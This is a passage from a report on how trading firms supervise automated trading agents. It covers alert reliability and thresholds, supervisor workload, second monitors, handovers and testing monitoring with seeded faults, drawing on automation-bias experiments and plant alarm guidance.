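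Dixon's aid raised a false alarm in 80% of normal trials, compared with 47% for the cockpit aid. A moderate number of extra false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, but a very large number can make an aid worse than having none. Alerts from both aids were still far more likely to be real than those on the invented trading desk. More than half were real, compared with one in 25 for the stricter system in the table. Results from aids with such a high share of real alerts cannot confirm the assumption that supervisors would act on 90% of real alerts when 96% of all alerts are false, and that assumption is probably generous.

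A small loss of confidence in silence can also change behaviour a good deal. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people were about 25% less likely to obey alarms without checking when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on silence dropped by a similar amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%.

Participants in these experiments could learn of misses. In Dixon's experiment, for example, the screen flashed red after every wrong response. A supervisor on a trading desk sees each false alarm within minutes but may never learn of a small fault that raised no alert. The supervisor would then come to doubt the alerts and assume that nothing is wrong when there are none, even if the system misses a third of all faults.

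### Telling supervisors what an alert is worth

A firm can give supervisors the information that experience does not, but the form of that information seems to matter. In the research that Schuler reviews, telling people an aid's hit rate did not improve their performance in one experiment, while telling them its positive predictive value led to more appropriate reliance in another. Positive predictive value is the probability that an alert is real, which is what a person wants to know when one appears.

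People also find counts easier to use than probabilities. In 1998, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given the same facts as numbers of patients. An alert could therefore include a line such as "2 of the last 50 alerts of this type were real", perhaps with the size of the loss in those two cases. In Schuler's experiments, participants with this kind of information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those without it, so a firm should not expect the line to make up for a bad alert.

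### Graded alerts and ranking

An alert with several levels can show the supervisor how strong the evidence is. For the market maker in the earlier example, the chance of a fault is roughly 2% at 12 rejections and about 40% at 15. The software could send a message at 12 and suspend the agent at 15.

The experimental evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe compared a simple alert with one that also had a middle level for doubtful cases, and found no overall benefit from the middle level. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when the tracking task was easy but more slowly when it was hard. Sorkin and colleagues had earlier found almost the reverse: a graded alert improved performance on the alerted task when the tracking was difficult. St. John and Manes found that graded alerts made people more accurate at a visual search, but their participants had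 no other task.

In the cockpit experiment, about half of the middle-level warnings (10 of 21) concerned real conflicts, compared with 30 of 37 at the top level. A middle-level warning leaves the recipient to do most of the checking, which could explain why it was unhelpful when that person was busy. On a trading desk, each alert level should therefore lead to a specific action. For example, a supervisor might respond to an alert at 12 rejections by comparing the agent with others trading the same shares before the next window ends. The firm should remove an amber alert if it wouldn't change what anyone does.

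When several alerts are waiting, the supervisor can sensibly rank them by multiplying the probability that each alert is real by the exposure the agent could add each minute. An alert with a 4% chance of being real, about an agent that could buy €3 million of shares a minute, scores €120,000. It should come before an alert with a 50% chance of being real about an agent that could add €5,000 a minute, which scores €2,500.

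When ranking alerts, software should put an alert near the top if it cannot calculate the exposure, because missing prices may be part of the fault. It should also group alerts that have the same source, as a good soft block does. Small alerts need a deadline, or a slow fault could stay at the bottom of the list for weeks while larger false alarms keep arriving.

### Reviewing thresholds after conditions change

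A threshold that suits a volatile market can be almost useless in a calm one. Suppose volatility doubles the normal rejection rate from 0.5% to 1%. The desk would have to raise its threshold from 15 to 24 rejections per window to keep false alerts as rare as before. Even in the volatile market, a fault that adds ten rejections to the average window would then trigger an alert in only 21% of windows, compared with 53% before.

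The greater danger is leaving the threshold at 24 after the normal rate returns to 0.5%. The same fault would then trigger an alert in only 2% of windows, and catching it would take about four hours on average, compared with about ten minutes under the old threshold. Citigroup similarly left its price-move limit at 15% instead of 5% for 26 months.

Staff get no alert when a threshold is too high, so a temporary increase should have an expiry date from the start. The software can restore the old value on that date unless an authorized person renews the increase and records why. Reviewers can compare the two thresholds on the last few weeks of orders. If the old one would have triggered three times a day, the market has not yet calmed enough, and the firm can extend the increase for another short period.

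Firms should also review thresholds when they recalibrate a model, since the new version may trade more often, at different times or in different shares. ESMA's warning about small recalibrations applies equally to the thresholds set after them. Some firms may want software to update the normal rate from recent data. This saves work, but it can cause the software to treat a fault as normal. If an agent's rejection rate grows by 10% a week and the software compares it only with the previous week's, the rate will triple in 12 weeks without any week looking unusual. The software should therefore also compare the rate with a fixed one from the version of the agent that the firm last tested.

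A firm should also look into a sudden drop in alerts. The agent may have improved or the market may have become quieter, but the control that produces the alerts may also have stopped working, as at Citigroup in 2021, where a software change had disabled it.

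## Workload, second monitors and handovers

Every alert threshold creates work for a person. None of the rules limits how many agents one supervisor may watch, so a firm has to set its own limit based on the time that alerts, routine checks and other duties take.

### How many alerts one person can handle

A supervisor who gets 20 alerts an hour and spends an average of two minutes on each has 40 minutes of work an hour, a load of 67%. Alerts can still pile up because they arrive at irregular intervals. Two may appear within ten seconds, while the supervisor is still busy with one that takes six minutes to resolve.

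The simplest queueing model assumes that alerts arrive at random, that one person deals with them in order, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Let *λ* be the number of alerts an hour and *μ* the number the person could handle in an hour of uninterrupted work. The load is *ρ* = *λ*/*μ*, and the average wait in hours before the person starts on an alert is

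*ρ*/(*μ* − *λ*).

When 20 alerts arrive an hour and capacity is 30 an hour, alerts wait four minutes on average. About one in eight waits more than ten minutes.

| Alerts an hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 35 | 117% | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 to 25 alerts an hour adds a quarter to the work but more than doubles the wait. In the last row, the supervisor also covers for a colleague whose desk produces 15 alerts an hour, and the backlog grows by an average of five alerts an hour. If the colleague is away for three hours, the supervisor will need a quiet spell to clear it.

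The wait uses up part of the time budget for each fault. A supervisor who needs four minutes to stop an agent on a quiet desk will need eight, on average, at 20 alerts an hour. If one alert in ten is urgent and the supervisor always takes urgent ones next, the average wait for urgent alerts falls to about 1.4 minutes, while the others wait only slightly longer than before. Even at 35 alerts an hour, urgent alerts would wait little more than two minutes, though some of the others might never get an answer. Prioritizing alerts this way depends on the software correctly identifying the urgent ones.

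A firm can use the load to work out how many agents one person can watch. Suppose each agent produces one two-minute alert every two hours and needs a one-minute position check every hour, so it takes two minutes of the supervisor's time per hour. If the firm caps the planned load at 50%, one person can watch 15 agents. The cap is a judgement, but the table supports it by showing that waits lengthen quickly above that level.

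Two supervisors can also share a single queue. They would then handle the 35 alerts an hour from both desks with an average wait of about one minute, which is shorter than either would manage on their own desk. But the software should assign each alert to one named person, because otherwise each supervisor may leave it to the other.

The firm also has to decide in advance what to do when the load exceeds the cap. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum review load for each reviewer, and say that a system above it should slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait, which would alert an overloaded desk head sooner than a count of missed faults. On a trading desk, pausing an agent can leave a position unhedged, so someone should decide which agents to pause while markets are calm, before the list is needed.

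### When alerts arrive together

The queueing model assumes that one alert doesn't make another more likely, which is badly wrong in a serious incident. Citigroup's system raised 284 alerts in six seconds. At two minutes each, one person would have needed nearly nine and a half hours to review them. Yet if those had been the only alerts in a five-day week, the average load would have been a comfortable 22%.

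The supervisor has to see such a burst of alerts as one event. Software could group the 284 alerts by trader and parent basket, and show a single line with the number of orders, their total value and the trader's telephone number. The supervisor could then ring the trader within two minutes.

Grouping alerts is safer than filtering them, which a Norwegian guide, *Principles for alarm systems design*, defines as making an alarm unavailable to the operator anywhere in the system. The guide also recommends a separate set of "key alarms" that operators can still see and use when everything else is overloaded. A trading desk could reserve part of the screen for a few alerts of this kind, such as a breach of the firm's total exposure limit, so that other alerts never displace them.

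### Alarm rates from chemical plants

People who run refineries and chemical plants have counted alarms for decades. The industry's standard guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from EEMUA, an association of engineering companies. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide's benchmark is an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Many plants would find this hard to meet. At an Esso site where operators normally faced three or four hundred alarms a day, investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

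Other sources give higher figures. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, a paper from a company that sells plant control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 12 alarms an hour per operator and calls for action above 18. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* mentions a study that found operators excessively loaded when they answered at least 20 alarms an hour and made more than 14 control adjustments, but doesn't identify the study. The supervisor with 20 alerts an hour would have more than three times EEMUA's steady rate and exceed Emerson's limit for action, even though a third of the hour is free in the queueing model.

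These numbers were developed for process plants, not trading. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act, whereas most of a trading desk's alerts may be false and take seconds to dismiss. A faulty agent can also do damage faster than many plant faults develop, so six alerts an hour could be too many if each needs an answer within 30 seconds. A firm should work out its own limit from handling times and time budgets, and recheck that limit if it is much higher than the plant figures.

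Some of the underlying ideas transfer to trading better than the alarm rates do. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. An alert that fails either test needs a redesign or an automatic stop. IChemE defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes, and considers it over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A trading desk could use a similar rule to call in a helper during a burst of alerts and keep them there until the burst ends. Emerson also calls for action when the ten most frequent alarms make up more than 20% of all alarms. If a single feed produces half of a desk's alerts, repairing it will help the supervisor more than hiring an assistant.

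The plant guidance also gives operators only limited credit for reducing risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts a risk reduction of up to a factor of ten for a low-integrity alarm function in which an operator has to act on an alarm. A trading firm that claims a larger reduction from its own supervisors should be able to produce evidence for it.

### Client calls and protected time

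A supervisor's other duties often increase at the same time as the alerts. Suppose that on a calm day ten alerts take 20 minutes of every hour and client calls take another 15, a load of 58%. When the market falls sharply, the alerts double and the calls take 35 minutes, so the supervisor has 75 minutes of work an hour, a load of 125%. Citigroup's covering desk was in a roughly similar situation.

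The same problem occurs in aviation. Dismukes, describing a NASA research project, says that crews mostly handle several tasks at once efficiently, but that preoccupation with one task at the expense of others is among the more common cockpit errors. In 1972, the crew of an L-1011 airliner became absorbed in a faulty landing gear light, did not notice that someone had accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and crashed. In a later case, a DC-9 crew preoccupied with an unstable approach landed with the wheels up.

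The simplest remedy is to have someone on the desk who doesn't take calls. In the falling-market example above, this would cut the supervisor's load from 125% to 67%. The experimental support is fairly good, since people in the 1993 gauge study caught failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task. However, nobody seems to have tested this on a trading floor. A supervisor with nothing else to do also has a harder time staying alert through a quiet afternoon.

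The independent monitor can give the agent full attention all day, but the trader in charge also has clients. Because EU rules still require the trader to monitor the agent, a small firm could protect the trader's attention only when it matters most, by sending calls to a colleague for the first ten minutes after the agent starts a large order, and again whenever the market moves by more than a set amount. The switch should happen automatically, because a trader in the middle of a difficult call is unlikely to decide to stop taking calls.

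Protected time works only if the supervisor knows what it is for. Faas and colleagues found in their workshops that people overseeing an AI system wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly and to have contact with others doing the same work. An instruction such as "Compare every agent's position with its instruction on the hour, and ring the trader about any difference above €50,000" is better than "Watch the screen" because it tells the supervisor what to do and when the task is finished.

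### Rotation and breaks

Attention can decline within the first half-hour of a watch, which supports short spells but does not show how short they should be. Covering the London session would take 16 handovers with half-hour spells and eight with hourly ones, and information can be lost at each handover. Having two people swap every hour between monitoring and other work is a reasonable compromise, because the person coming back already knows most of the day's orders. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a firm could compare the arrangement with longer spells on its own desk.

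Active checking may be easier to sustain than passive watching. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses by clicking to reveal the raw data. Over 48 minutes without a break, participants who worked alone checked slightly more often as time went on. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a fault.

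Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of the decisions for people, to maintain their skill and interest. For example, a trader could execute one small order a day by hand. The gauge studies offer a little support for this, since people with constant automation improved after the researchers switched it off.

Breaks need as much planning as shifts. A supervisor who gets 20 alerts an hour will miss about three during a ten-minute break, and any of them could concern an agent with a two-minute time budget. Someone has to explicitly take over, or the agents that can't be left alone have to pause.

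### What a second monitor adds

If one monitor misses 40% of faults, a second looks like a cheap improvement. When each misses 40% and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. With a correlation *r* between their misses, and each missing a share *q*, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If two monitors each miss 40% of problems and their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of problems. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises this to 28%. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor catches nothing the first missed, so the rate is 40%, the same as with one monitor.

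The two monitors can miss the same faults without influencing each other. Suppose half of all faults are easy to spot and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each monitor misses 75%. Each monitor then misses 40% of faults overall. Even if they work in separate rooms, both will miss 56% of the hard faults and almost none of the easy ones, or 28% of all faults.

Now suppose the second monitor uses different data, so that the faults that are hard for one person to spot are easy for the other. Each still misses 40% of faults, but both miss the same fault less than 4% of the time. A firm can therefore gain more by giving the second monitor different data than by finding a more observant one.

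Shared screens are the most obvious reason that two monitors miss the same error. If both read positions from the order system and its count is wrong, both will see the wrong number. A shared filter is worse because it can hide the evidence from everyone. Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Two people who know that a client trades in large sizes may both overlook an extra zero in one of its orders. The independent monitor should therefore take positions from the exchange's drop copy and prices from another supplier, and compare the result with the client's written instruction. The back-office clerks who caught so many of the energy traders' errors often did much the same thing.

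### When two people each do less

The calculation so far assumes that each person monitors as carefully as they would alone. But people may put less effort into a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing.

In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants believed they shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation. They could not see or talk to the partner, and the experimenters told them only the team's performance would count. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, the partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

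If both partners had checked independently and as often as the solo participants, they would have covered about 137. The pairs did better than solo participants in the first eight minutes, but most of that advantage then disappeared as paired participants checked less and solo participants checked more. With only 36 participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the second person.

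*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two follow-up experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the task and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and adding a second person improved the team's result.

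We can apply these findings to the earlier example, though the experiments used a different task. If sharing the work cuts each monitor's catches by a quarter, each misses 55% of faults instead of 40%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both monitors miss 43% of faults, so the firm would have been slightly better off with one person working alone, who misses 40%.

### Crews and accountability

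Pilots normally work in pairs, so researchers on automation bias tested whether a second crew member helps. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) found that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. According to Skitka's NASA report, both students in each of the 48 two-person crews had to monitor the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve.

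Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of crew size. Two independent monitors who each missed events at that rate would together have missed about 0.6. The shared display and aid may explain part of the gap, and so may the arithmetic problems the co-pilot had to solve. This extra work makes the co-pilot a fair stand-in for a risk officer who has reports to finish.

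Holding people accountable may work better than adding people. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots of aircraft with airline-type cockpits accountable made no significant difference in simulated flights with automation failures.

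In a later analysis of their data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the experimenters' instructions, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to describe themselves as responsible. Professionals may also already feel accountable enough that an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, a memo reminding traders of their duties would also add little.

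The best-supported step is to make each monitor's work visible. The firm can record who checked which agent and when, and tell each person their own results, not only the desk's. The second monitor should record a conclusion before seeing the first one's. Firms should be wary of adding a third or fourth monitor to the same screen. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still beat one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

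### A handover that somebody accepts

The agents keep trading when one supervisor takes over from another. Citigroup's cover arrangement relied only on a "general understanding". A short written handover takes a few minutes.

| Item | What the outgoing supervisor writes | What the incoming supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Open alerts | "Agent 14 suspended at 11:20, frozen price feed, cause not yet fixed" | Finds each alert on the screen |
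| Unusual orders | "Pension fund buying 500,000 shares, 310,000 done, will speed up near the close" | Compares the position with the instruction |
| Limits changed | "Price-move limit raised from 5% to 8%, expires at 14:00" | Checks the value in the system |
| Authority to stop | "You can stop any agent on this desk. Ring the head of risk to stop the firm" | Logs in and confirms that the stop control is available |
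| Acknowledgement | The time, and the name of the person taking over | Accepts by name, and says if the load is too high |

The most important part of a handover is the acknowledgement. The outgoing supervisor remains responsible and stays at the desk until the incoming one accepts. If nobody accepts within a few minutes, the software should alert the desk head and then pause the agents that can't run unwatched. An email saying "please keep an eye on our orders" doesn't transfer responsibility, because the recipient may be away from the desk.

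The incoming supervisor also needs the right to refuse a handover. Someone who already handles 20 alerts an hour should not accept another 15, and the handover form can show the combined load. If two desks each get ten alerts an hour, either supervisor can cover both at 67% load. If both desks already run at 67% on an ordinary day, neither supervisor can cover for the other.

The supervisors should check the items against the system instead of relying on memory. Pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues sometimes "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor could likewise tell a colleague in good faith that the position matched the instruction when nobody had compared them.

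The screen should show the name of one person in charge at any moment, and the name should change at a recorded time. If both people keep watching for a while after the handover, the newcomer has time to ask questions, but each may think that the other is in charge. The firm should also avoid handovers around the opening, the close and scheduled economic announcements, when alerts are most likely to arrive in bursts. None of the experiments tested a handover of this kind, so the procedure is based on failures in practice and on workload calculations.

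### Holidays and time zones

Citigroup's error happened on a British public holiday, when exchanges in continental Europe were open. The monitoring rota should follow the calendars of the exchanges where the agents trade, not the office calendar. At the start of the year, the firm should compare the two and mark every day when an agent can trade while its usual supervisor, the independent monitor or technical support is away. On those days the firm can arrange named cover, lower the agents' limits or leave some agents switched off.

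Clock changes cause smaller gaps in supervision. Europe and the United States change their clocks on different dates, so for a few weeks a year the New York market opens at 13:30 in London instead of 14:30. During those weeks, a rota that sends a supervisor to the New York screens at 14:15 London time leaves the first 45 minutes of trading unsupervised. Recording each shift relative to the exchange's opening prevents the gap.

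A firm with offices in several time zones can pass monitoring from Singapore to London to New York, so that nobody has to watch through the night. Each office has to be able to stop agents that another office started. The New York supervisor may see a problem at 20:00 London time, after the trader who set up the agent has gone home, and should not need that trader's permission to suspend the agent. Restarting it requires someone who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing, and if that person is asleep, the agent can usually stay off until morning.

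## Testing whether the monitoring works

A firm can test whether its supervisors notice faults by planting artificial ones, known as seeded faults, in what they monitor and counting how many they catch. Waiting for real faults takes too long. A complete rota shows that somebody was on duty, and login records may show that they were at their desk, but neither shows whether they would have noticed a fault. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

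### What airports learned from false threats

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells the screener the result. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

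Besides measuring screeners' performance, the false images make targets more common, which matters because people miss more of the targets they rarely see. The images also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. A supervisor whose agents develop one fault a year gets too little practice and feedback.

The records can also show when attention fails. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of screeners at working checkpoints. When their workload was high, they detected fewer of the false threats after ten minutes.

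It is harder to judge one screener. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling data, using a large library of images representative of the items screeners have to find, and taking account of each image's difficulty. A knife seen end-on beneath a laptop is harder to find than a pistol lying on a shirt, so two screeners with the same detection rate may not be equally good. The same is true of two supervisors if one had to find a runaway agent and the other a slow drift.

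### Designing a seeded-fault programme

A firm should start by testing with faults that have already happened, on its own desks or elsewhere, such as a basket entered in the wrong units, an agent that keeps buying after it has filled its parent order, or a price feed that freezes at a plausible value. Many of the tests should use faults that raise no alert. If every fault raised one, the firm would measure only how well people respond to alerts, and would miss the omission errors that laboratory experiments suggest are likely.

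A test of the monitoring must not send false orders to a market, so the safest method is to replay a recorded trading day on a test system with a fault added. Because the supervisor knows that the replay is an exercise, it tests whether they can recognise the fault but is weaker evidence of whether they would notice it on a working day.

A shadow system tests supervisors in conditions closer to their normal work. It copies live data to the supervisor's screen and adds a fictitious agent that has no connection to any exchange. This agent should run every day, usually without a fault, so that its presence doesn't reveal a test. The firm must keep the agent's positions out of the accounts, the real exposure figures and any report to a regulator.

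A shadow test can disrupt real trading. A supervisor who sees the fictitious agent buying without limit might cancel every order on the desk, including the hedges of agents that are working properly. A test controller from the independent risk team should therefore follow each test, reveal it before the supervisor stops anything real, and end it at once if a genuine problem appears. The firm should first try this arrangement on a test system.

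The tests should fall at random times on both calm and busy days, including the opening, lunch cover, the quiet part of the afternoon and the minutes after a handover. Some should contain no fault, only behaviour that looks odd, such as an agent that rightly speeds up after takeover news. Otherwise a supervisor who suspends every agent at the slightest doubt would get a perfect score.

For each test, the controller records when the supervisor notices the fault, diagnoses it and stops it. Suppose an agent's count of its purchases fails at 10:00:00. The supervisor opens the agent's position display at 10:02:10, tells a colleague at 10:03:30 that the count has failed, and suspends the agent at 10:04:05. Noticing took 130 seconds, diagnosis 80 and action 35. If the agent was buying €3 million of shares a minute, it bought more than €12 million before it stopped. A firm that accepts only €2 million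 of unintended exposure should record this test as a miss, even though the supervisor found the fault.

Average response times can leave out faults that the supervisor never noticed. If a supervisor stops five faults in two minutes each and never notices another five, the average response time is still two minutes. The share of all faults stopped within their time budgets is a better measure.

### What to change after a miss

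A supervisor who misses a fault wasn't necessarily careless. Gaube and colleagues point out that the right information may not have been available, or the person may have misinterpreted it. The controller can often find out what went wrong by asking the supervisor what they saw, then giving a colleague the same fault in a quiet replay.

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors miss the fault even in a quiet replay | The screen hides the evidence or does not show it | Add a display or an alert |
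| They catch it in a quiet replay but miss it on a busy desk | Other work takes their attention | Remove duties or give them fewer agents |
| They see the wrong figure but think it is normal | They have nothing to compare it with | Show the expected figure beside it, and train them |
| They find the fault but exceed the time budget | A person is too slow for this fault | Add an automatic limit or slow the agent |
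| They know what is wrong but wait for permission | They lack authority, or doubt that they have it | Let them stop the agent alone |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. That makes sense if one tired person misses an error that everyone else catches. If three out of four supervisors miss the same error, the firm should change the screen or add a limit before it retrains anybody.

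### How many tests are enough

If a desk misses a share *q* of faults and the tests are independent, the probability that it catches all of *n* seeded faults is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Supervisors who miss 5% of faults have a 4.8% chance of catching 59 out of 59. If a firm's supervisors catch all 59, the firm can therefore claim with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 5%. With 58 tests, the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support that claim.

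| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if supervisors miss none | Tests needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The firm has to choose the number of tests and the pass mark in advance. Suppose it plans 59 tests, sees one miss and extends the series to 93. Under this approach, a desk with a 5% miss rate can pass with either no misses in 59 tests or one in 93, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

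A good desk can easily fail a test that requires catching 59 faults in a row. Supervisors who miss only 2% of faults would fail it about 70% of the time. A failure therefore means the firm has not shown that its miss rate is below 5%, though the true rate may be.

Most desks will have far fewer test results. If supervisors miss two of 20 test faults, the best estimate of their miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Ten misses in 100 tests would give the same estimate with a narrower interval of about 5% to 18%.

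A small desk that runs two tests a month needs almost two and a half years to complete 59 tests, and its staff, screens and agents will have changed by then. It can pool its results with those of similar desks or accept a wide range for its estimated miss rate. Pooling measures only the average, which can conceal a weak desk. If ten desks each catch all six of their seeded faults, the firm has 60 catches and can claim an average miss rate below 5%. But a desk that misses 30% of faults still has a 12% chance of catching all six.

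Pooling different kinds of fault can hide a high miss rate for one kind. Suppose supervisors catch all 50 faults that raise alerts but miss four of ten silent ones. Their overall miss rate is under 7%, but their miss rate for silent faults is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The firm should report the two rates separately. It should also avoid repeating the same few faults with the same few people, because 59 such tests provide much less information than 59 independent ones.

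A small number of tests can reveal poor monitoring more easily than it can confirm good monitoring. If supervisors miss 40% of faults, five tests have a 92% chance of producing at least one miss. An examiner who visits for a day could therefore learn something useful by choosing five past incidents and asking to see them replayed. Showing that a remedy worked takes much longer, because a firm would need roughly 80 tests before the change and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20%.

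### Training people with failures

Seeded faults can also change how people monitor. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with results analysed for 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to reveal the raw data.

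The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it did fail during training, missing two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave them feedback on the faults they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Students who had experienced missed alarms requested about a third more raw data during fault-free periods. At the first missed alarm in the test, 18% of them made an omission error, compared with 80% of those who had received only the warning. At the second, the figures were 18% and 22%, apparently because the warning-only group had learned from the first.

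The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier study described by Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed people to wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid gave no alert. A trading firm therefore has to train supervisors for both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. A supervisor who has learned to look for faults without alerts may still believe software that wrongly reports a frozen price feed as repaired.

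Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis does seem to reduce later commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar simulation in 2010. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times in between.

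Both experiments were small, used students, and tracked the effects only for hours. In the longer sessions of the 2010 experiment, people checked slightly more after an early failure of the aid, and kept doing so for the full two hours even as their trust in it partly recovered. Neither experiment shows whether supervisors will still check more months after training. A firm could find out by varying the interval between tests.

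The results also affect how a firm should interpret its own figures. A supervisor's first seeded fault tests them before the programme has influenced them, but by the later ones they have learned from it. The later results are a fair guide to normal performance if the tests continue all year, but may well reflect an unusually alert desk if an auditor runs the tests for a single week.

### Objections to seeded faults

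Staff may learn to recognise the tests, for example by noticing that the fictitious agent never appears in the clearing records or that faults tend to occur on the days when the controller visits. Airports have a similar difficulty, since projected threats do not always look realistic. A large library of test faults and random timing help. After each test, the controller should also ask whether the supervisor suspected it was one, and compare the detection rates for suspected and unsuspected tests. It is more dangerous for a supervisor to dismiss a real fault as a test, so supervisors must treat every fault as real until the software or the controller identifies it as a test.

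Drills also take attention from real trading. A ten-minute weekly test occupies less than half a percent of a supervisor's time in the London session, but it may coincide with a real fault. This matters most on busy days, which are also when a firm most wants to know how well its monitoring works. The firm can run its hardest tests in a replay, with colleagues playing impatient clients on the telephone, and limit shadow tests to workloads that leave the supervisor some time to spare.

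The objection that tests may not resemble the next real fault is harder to answer. It is supported by the training experiments, in which practice with one kind of failure did little to help with another. A Citigroup desk that had practised on the rejected sale of 2018 might have become better at spotting one missing order, but no better at recognising 284 alerts from one trader. Firms can seed only faults that someone has imagined, so their test results probably overstate how well supervisors would handle a new one.

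The firm should vary its tests and limit the claims it draws from them. It should add new faults to the tests after every incident and material change, and ask people from outside the desk to invent others. A desk that misses 10% of faults would catch 59 in a row only about once in 500 attempts, so a long run of successes may mean that the supervisors are very good or that the tests are too easy. An examiner can tell which only by looking at the faults used in the tests.

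### Indicators from ordinary work

Seeded faults test monitoring only occasionally, while a desk's systems record what staff do all day. Those records are easy to analyse, but a poor result on any measure can have an innocent explanation, and staff who know about the measure can improve their figures without monitoring any better.

| Indicator | What it may show | How it can mislead | How staff can game it |
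|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed within seconds | Nobody checked the cause | Repeats of an alert that someone has just investigated need little time | Leave each alert open for a minute before closing it |
| Bulk overrides | The trader dismissed warnings unread | One harmless cause can produce hundreds of warnings | Override them in small batches |
| Alerts nobody opened | Nobody was watching | The supervisor may have read the summary line and telephoned the trader | Open every alert and close it again |
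| Fewer interventions over time | Supervisors have stopped questioning the agents | The agents may have improved | Query a few harmless orders each week |
| Review time that does not rise with complexity | People are skimming | A better display may have made hard cases quicker | Keep difficult cases on the screen for longer |

The last two rows adapt measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who oversee AI agents. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A trading desk could compare how often supervisors consult a second source for a €50 million order and for a €50,000 one.

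Alert closing times are more useful if the firm also measures how long a proper check takes. If a supervisor needs at least 15 seconds to open the position display and compare it with the client's instruction, a new alert closed in four seconds probably wasn't checked properly. A closing time of two minutes is much weaker evidence that the check was done, because the supervisor may have spent that time on something else, such as a phone call.

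An audit log can make a check look complete even when the supervisor didn't properly take in the data. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, five had opened all the data they needed to reject it. Reichenbach and colleagues asked the students afterwards what they had seen, and concluded that four of these five had looked at the data without properly taking it in. To find this kind of error, somebody has to ask the supervisor what the figures were.

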